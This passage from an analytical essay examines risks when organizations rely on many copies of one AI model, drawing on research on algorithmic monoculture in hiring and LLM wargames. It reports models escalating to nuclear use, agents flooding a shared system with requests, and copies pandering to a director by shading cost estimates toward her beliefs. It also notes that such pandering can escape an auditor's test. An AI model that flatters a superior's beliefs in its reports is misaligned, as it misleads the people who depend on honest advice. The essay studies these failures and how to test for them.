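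Identical weights therefore don't prevent conflict when the copies have different goals. They may have made the conflict worse, since each copy had the same tendency to interpret conflicting instructions as hostility. They may also have made peace easier, because a copy ready for a truce faced rivals that were likely to be ready too. Anthropic didn't test groups of people or groups that mixed different models, so the experiment can't separate these effects.

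Some runs also count against the prediction of all-or-nothing refusal. In the runs Anthropic classed as passivity, every copy but one gave up and refused to escalate further. The three copies had the same weights, but by then they had been through different events and held different positions on the machine. Refusals are likely to occur together only when the copies face the same request in the same circumstances.

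Copies can escalate together even when they aren't quarrelling or trying to please anyone. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a computer system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with automatic requests, sent 30 times a second. One run recorded 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. Each agent's requests made the system more congested for the others, and they all responded to congestion in the same way, whereas a few agents that waited longer between requests would have eased the load.

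These experiments don't test the outbidding model, because they had no director who adopted the boldest proposal. They do show that b in that model can depend heavily on instructions. A company that tells one copy to cut costs and another to protect quality could start a turf war between them.

### Wargames with language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 put language models in charge of international crises or asked them for advice. They measured how far the models escalated, but not whether they did so to please a superior.

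In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In three of the 21 games, a model faced a copy of itself. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and displays of force. Facing a copy evidently does not guarantee either peace or war. But each model played itself only once, and the Claude and GPT-5.2 games used different scenarios, so the difference in outcomes may not come from the models alone.

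GPT-5.2 was restrained only in games without a deadline, where its highest level of escalation had a median of 175 on a scale where 1,000 was all-out nuclear war, compared with 900 in games with a deadline. Payne suspects that approval training gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If Payne is right, an organization of copies could look cautious for months, and then all the copies could lose their caution in the same week as a deadline approaches.

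The three models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none of them chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even minor ones, in any game. The models come from three different developers, so mixing them would not have added this check on escalation.

In an earlier experiment, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) varied the randomness of the copies directly. It simulated eight countries over 14 days, all run by one small model, Mistral-7B. Halving the setting that controls random sampling reduced the average escalation score by 38%, and bringing it almost to zero reduced the score by 48%. The scoring offers a simpler explanation for these reductions than the outbidding formula does. The most peaceful actions scored −2 and a nuclear attack 60, so an unusual move could raise the average far more than it could lower it. A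 smaller σ in the outbidding formula would have a similar effect, but the formula involves a superior who chooses the boldest action, and the simulation had none.

Instructions had an even larger effect than randomness. When Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words telling the countries to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, the average score fell by 57%. The result comes from one small, old model, which they chose partly because they expected it to escalate more readily than larger ones.

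They also point to a result from the 2024 wargame they based theirs on. Of the five models in that game, the one that had no approval training escalated the most. Together with GPT-5.2's restraint, this suggests that approval training may often make copies more cautious about violence, even if it also makes them more agreeable. The comparison is loose, because the models differed in other ways too.

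*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varied only the language between conditions and found that some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Language is another feature of the setting that all the copies in an office would share, and it has nothing to do with anyone's wishes.

Jensen and colleagues came closest to testing pandering. Their scenarios about arms control and about acquiring nuclear weapons always included a sentence reporting an official's opinion, so there was no version without it for comparison. Their escalation scenarios did have a version without added sentences. Adding that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. But those additions changed the apparent danger, not what a leader wanted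 to hear. To measure pandering, researchers could vary the official's opinion or leave it out. They could then let a leader choose among the advisers' answers for several rounds, and compare copies of one model with a group of different models.

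## Parallels with algorithmic monoculture, and where they stop

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same crop variety. Most of the research concerns employers who screen job applicants with the same software. These employers are in a similar position to the director with her twenty copies, and some of the findings apply to her directly.

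### A better ranking that leads to worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without a disaster. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate one that a vendor offers to both.

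Suppose candidates A, B and C are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. Under the Mallows model, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each wrong pair divides the ranking's probability by 2 if the ranking is private and by 2.15 if it is shared. The shared ranking is therefore slightly more accurate, and puts A first 59% of the time, compared with 57% for a private one.

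| Average value of the person hired | Private rankings | Shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| By the firm that goes first | $142,900 | $146,600 |
| By the firm that goes second | $105,400 | $100,000 |
| Total | $248,300 | $246,600 |

The firm that goes second loses more than the first firm gains. It loses when the first firm hires B by mistake, leaving A available. A ranking that wrongly put B first is more likely than usual to have misplaced A as well, so the shared ranking has A next only 68% of the time, while a fresh private ranking would put A above C 76% of the time.

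Each firm still gains from using the shared ranking, by about $3,100 on average if its rival uses a private one and about $250 if its rival uses the shared one too. So both adopt it, and each ends up about $850 worse off than if neither had.

The harm from monoculture is usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the firms lose about 4%. The harm disappears under one standard model of ranking. In a simulation with fifteen candidates, a firm did better using its competitor's ranking than using an equally accurate ranking of its own.

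They also describe a committee filling two posts. After hiring its first choice, it may do better to reconvene the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh than to hire its original runner-up. The director would face the same choice if she wanted to build on two of three possible sites. But a copy that reads the same file will mostly reproduce the previous copy's ranking, including its mistakes, so reconvening a committee of copies gains little.

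### Applicants rejected everywhere

Monoculture can also harm the people being judged. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. In its experiments, training several models on the same data reliably increased this homogenization, but building them from the same general-purpose model had mixed effects.

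Several of the same researchers later obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or didn't, which usually determined whether a person read the application. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found that 10% of people who applied for four positions got no recommendations. At the average rejection rate of 42%, independent decisions would have produced about 3%. Even among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got none.

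For comparison, they re-examined an experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. Those companies screened in various ways, and the jobs were all entry-level, so the two sets of records aren't strictly comparable. But the comparison suggests that ordinary recruitment gives people second chances that they partly lose when companies screen with a single vendor's models.

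The models didn't remove those chances entirely. When Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. An applicant would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. These models all used the same game results, but they differed from one another. Copies of one model with the same instructions would give an applicant even fewer chances.

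An applicant whom everyone rejects may also just be weak. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that researchers can't say whether models agree "too much" without choosing what independence would look like and which models and questions to compare. The same caution applies to the twenty copies, which may agree about the factory because the evidence is plain.

### Training models that fail separately

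A developer could try to train several models that make errors on different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) found that whether one data set is enough for this depends on where the errors come from. Training usually involves random numbers generated from a "seed". If an unlucky seed causes a model's error on some case, training again on the same data with new seeds will often fix it.

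They proved this for training methods that are stable, meaning that with a fixed seed, the model's answer to a given question rarely changes when the data set does. If ρ is the probability that it does change (here not the error correlation) and q is one model's chance of getting the question wrong, the chance that k models all get it wrong is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible data sets. With q at 0.05 and ρ at 0.01, three models would all be wrong at most 0.8% of the time, for at least nine data sets in ten. Three copies of one model would all be wrong whenever one was.

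New seeds don't help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose 1% of building projects are on old industrial land, where costs behave differently. A data set of 100 projects has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and if it contains none, every model trained on it may misjudge such a site. Bringing that chance below 0.1% takes 688 projects. Cohen and colleagues conclude that running several models gives false security on such cases unless independent data back them. They usually prefer to train each model on separate data if there is enough for all of them.

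The theorems cover yes/no classification, so they don't apply directly to language models. But if pandering comes from raters who prefer agreement, the cause is in the data, and retraining with a new random seed probably wouldn't remove it. Copies of one finished model don't even differ in seed, because they all come from the same training run.

### A defence of monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. It examines objections about exclusion, agency and information. Hedden is a philosopher, and Raghavan also worked on the 2021 result.

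The exclusion objection is the best known. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary society in which only warriors prosper and a single test at sixteen selects them. A child whose talents the test doesn't measure has no other way to become a warrior, so the test's flaws matter far more than they would if there were several tests.

Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms choose. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all, because one firm's runner-up is often the next firm's best remaining candidate. Monoculture might still exclude a whole ethnic group more often, but that depends on how the algorithms are biased. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom,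 sharing one would guarantee that group's exclusion. If none did, sharing one would ensure that no group was excluded, while a mixture of algorithms could still exclude one by chance.

On agency, critics might worry that applicants can't learn from one rejection and do better at the next firm, or that a single algorithm would be easy to game. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would respond to things people can change, such as qualifications, and that many separate application processes favour people with the time and money to apply widely. Applicants can also learn to game one firm out of many, and averaging several algorithms into one makes gaming less rewarding than real improvement.

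They find the information objection stronger. Separate algorithms can correct one another's errors, but if a shared algorithm underrates a good candidate early on, nobody hires him or discovers the mistake. They reply that human recruiters make correlated errors too, that a firm can profit by finding good people its rivals' algorithm misses, and that a vendor could pool many algorithms into one "ensemble". In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, the ensemble found the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse. However, they doubt that such an ensemble is always practical to build.

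### Which answers hold inside one organization

The reply about exclusion works only where the number of places is fixed. If the director has money for two of ten projects, two will go ahead whatever bias the copies have. But if she funds every project the copies judge profitable, nothing limits how many good ones they reject. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the reply does not work for cases like film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor.

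Their reply about tricks is also weaker here. A department head who finds that the copies approve any proposal with a confident summary can use the same trick on all twenty. Unlike an applicant, she doesn't have to choose one target among many.

The argument from competition doesn't apply here either. A firm that finds overlooked talent keeps the profit, but a copy gains nothing by looking for evidence that the others lack, so the director has to ask for it. She does have an incentive to add a second model if it would improve her decisions overall, because all the harm from the copies' mistakes falls on her own company. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, by contrast, each of the two firms uses the shared ranking because it ignores the harm to its rival.

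Pooling helps only where the copies hold different information, and it leaves a shared lean intact.

In Hedden and Raghavan's analysis, options are overlooked because agents share records, so giving each copy its own record is a cheaper remedy than adding a second model. Suppose a good supplier delivers late 30% of the time, and the buying agents drop any supplier whose first delivery is late. If five copies share one record, they all drop this supplier 30% of the time. If each keeps its own record and places its own first order, all five drop it about 0.2% of the time. Copies with identical weights can therefore explore as well as different models would, as long as their experiences differ.

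### Errors that follow the superior

Hiring markets where employers use the same algorithm and organizations staffed by copies of one model go wrong in some of the same ways. Errors coincide, a second opinion often repeats the first, and a test of one user's accuracy can be misleading about the whole group.

For example, suppose a copy's cost estimates are typically off by $8 million and a human analyst's by $10 million. A test of individual accuracy would favour the copy. But if the correlation between errors is 0.53 for the copies and 0.1 for the analysts, the average of twenty copies' estimates is typically off by $6.0 million, compared with $3.8 million for twenty analysts.

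A hiring algorithm that undervalues a certain kind of applicant does so no matter who uses it, but the direction of a pandering error depends on what the superior believes. Suppose the factory will really cost $100 million, the copies would estimate this cost correctly on their own, and their pandering weight λ is 0.4. The director should build only if the cost is below $97 million, and she follows their report.

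| Director's belief | Copies' report | Her decision without the report | Her decision with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | Don't build | Don't build |
| $96 million | $98.4 million | Build | Don't build |
| $90 million | $96 million | Build | Build |
| $80 million | $92 million | Build | Build |

The copies correct her when she is slightly wrong and fail to correct her when she is badly wrong. When she is right, they do no harm. So she could work with them for years, find their advice sound on every project she understood well, and be let down on the one she had misjudged. (The calculation assumes that λ stays the same for extreme opinions. Copies may resist a wildly wrong figure more firmly.)

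Human yes-men fail her in the same way, but among twenty people, a few would probably have a λ low enough to report a figure above $97 million.

This also changes how an auditor should test the copies. An auditor can find a hiring algorithm's bias by submitting applications. But if he asks the copies for cost estimates without mentioning the director's opinion, they will give the right answer every time, and he will miss the pandering.

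In other respects the director is better off than a job applicant. An applicant sees only his own rejections and can't tell whether they came from one algorithm or several. The director receives all the reports, knows which model wrote them, and can change the covering note or the model.

### Whether people absorb the models' errors

Correlated errors do more damage if people who read the models' answers pick up those errors. Spiro looked for this effect in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. Versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors were closely correlated, as in other such studies.

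To see whether those errors had spread, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The volunteers' combined forecasts had moved somewhat toward the models' answers, but both had also moved toward the truth. After Spiro allowed for that, the forecasts had moved only an extra 0.2 percentage points toward the models' answers for every 10 points between those answers and the volunteers' earlier forecasts, which could easily be chance.

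This is weak evidence that errors don't spread. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the true effect could have been three times as large. The later forecasts dated from early 2023, about two months after the launch, when few people were used to asking a chatbot and the models Spiro tested didn't exist. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecast was much more accurate than any of the models, so their situation is very different from that of a director who reads twenty matching reports from her own staff.

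Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models were too confident that something would happen. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were already very similar, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but that figure comes from only 60 questions, and the change may be noise. Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing.

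If so, the director may share the copies' errors before she asks them anything. If people in general underestimate building costs and the copies learned to do the same, their reports will confirm her figure even if λ is zero.

### One test, one repair and one bad update

Uniformity has advantages, some of which appear in the monoculture research itself. Hedden and Raghavan note that faults may be easier to find when every result comes from a single algorithm, because investigators don't have to work out how many different algorithms interacted. Bommasani and colleagues could test how each applicant would have fared with hundreds of models only because software can repeat a judgement on demand, while nobody could put 939 applicants through 495 human recruiters.

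The director needs only one test to cover every copy in a given setting. If the copies endorse bad plans about 20% of the time, a test on 400 old projects will measure that rate to within about two percentage points. To measure the rate equally well for each of twenty people, she would need 8,000 judgements.

However, an average over many settings can hide a fault in some of them. Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants, above the 80% level that US regulators use as a warning sign. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions fell below 80% by more than chance could easily explain. The director should likewise test the copies separately on questions, on assigned tasks, and with and without her opinion in the file.

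Repairs, like test results, apply to every copy. If the developer retrains the model to pander less, all twenty copies improve at once, whereas twenty people would each have to unlearn the habit, and some never would.

A bad update spreads just as fast, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did. Suppose one office has twenty people who become unreliable independently, and another has twenty copies that all become unreliable together. If each worker has a 2% chance of going wrong in a given month, both offices average 0.4 unreliable workers a month. Among the people, there is a 33% chance that at least one goes wrong and almost no chance that all do. Among the copies, there is a 2% chance that all twenty go wrong and a 98% chance that none does. If each unreliable report does the same amount of harm, the two offices are equally good. If the company can cope with a few bad reports but not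 with twenty, the office of people is safer.

The director can reduce this risk if the developer lets her choose which version each copy runs. She could move two copies to the new version and keep eighteen on the old one. She could then give both versions the same 200 old projects, again with an enthusiastic covering note to bring out any pandering. If the old version endorsed bad plans 20% of the time and the new one 35%, the difference would be more than three times its standard error.
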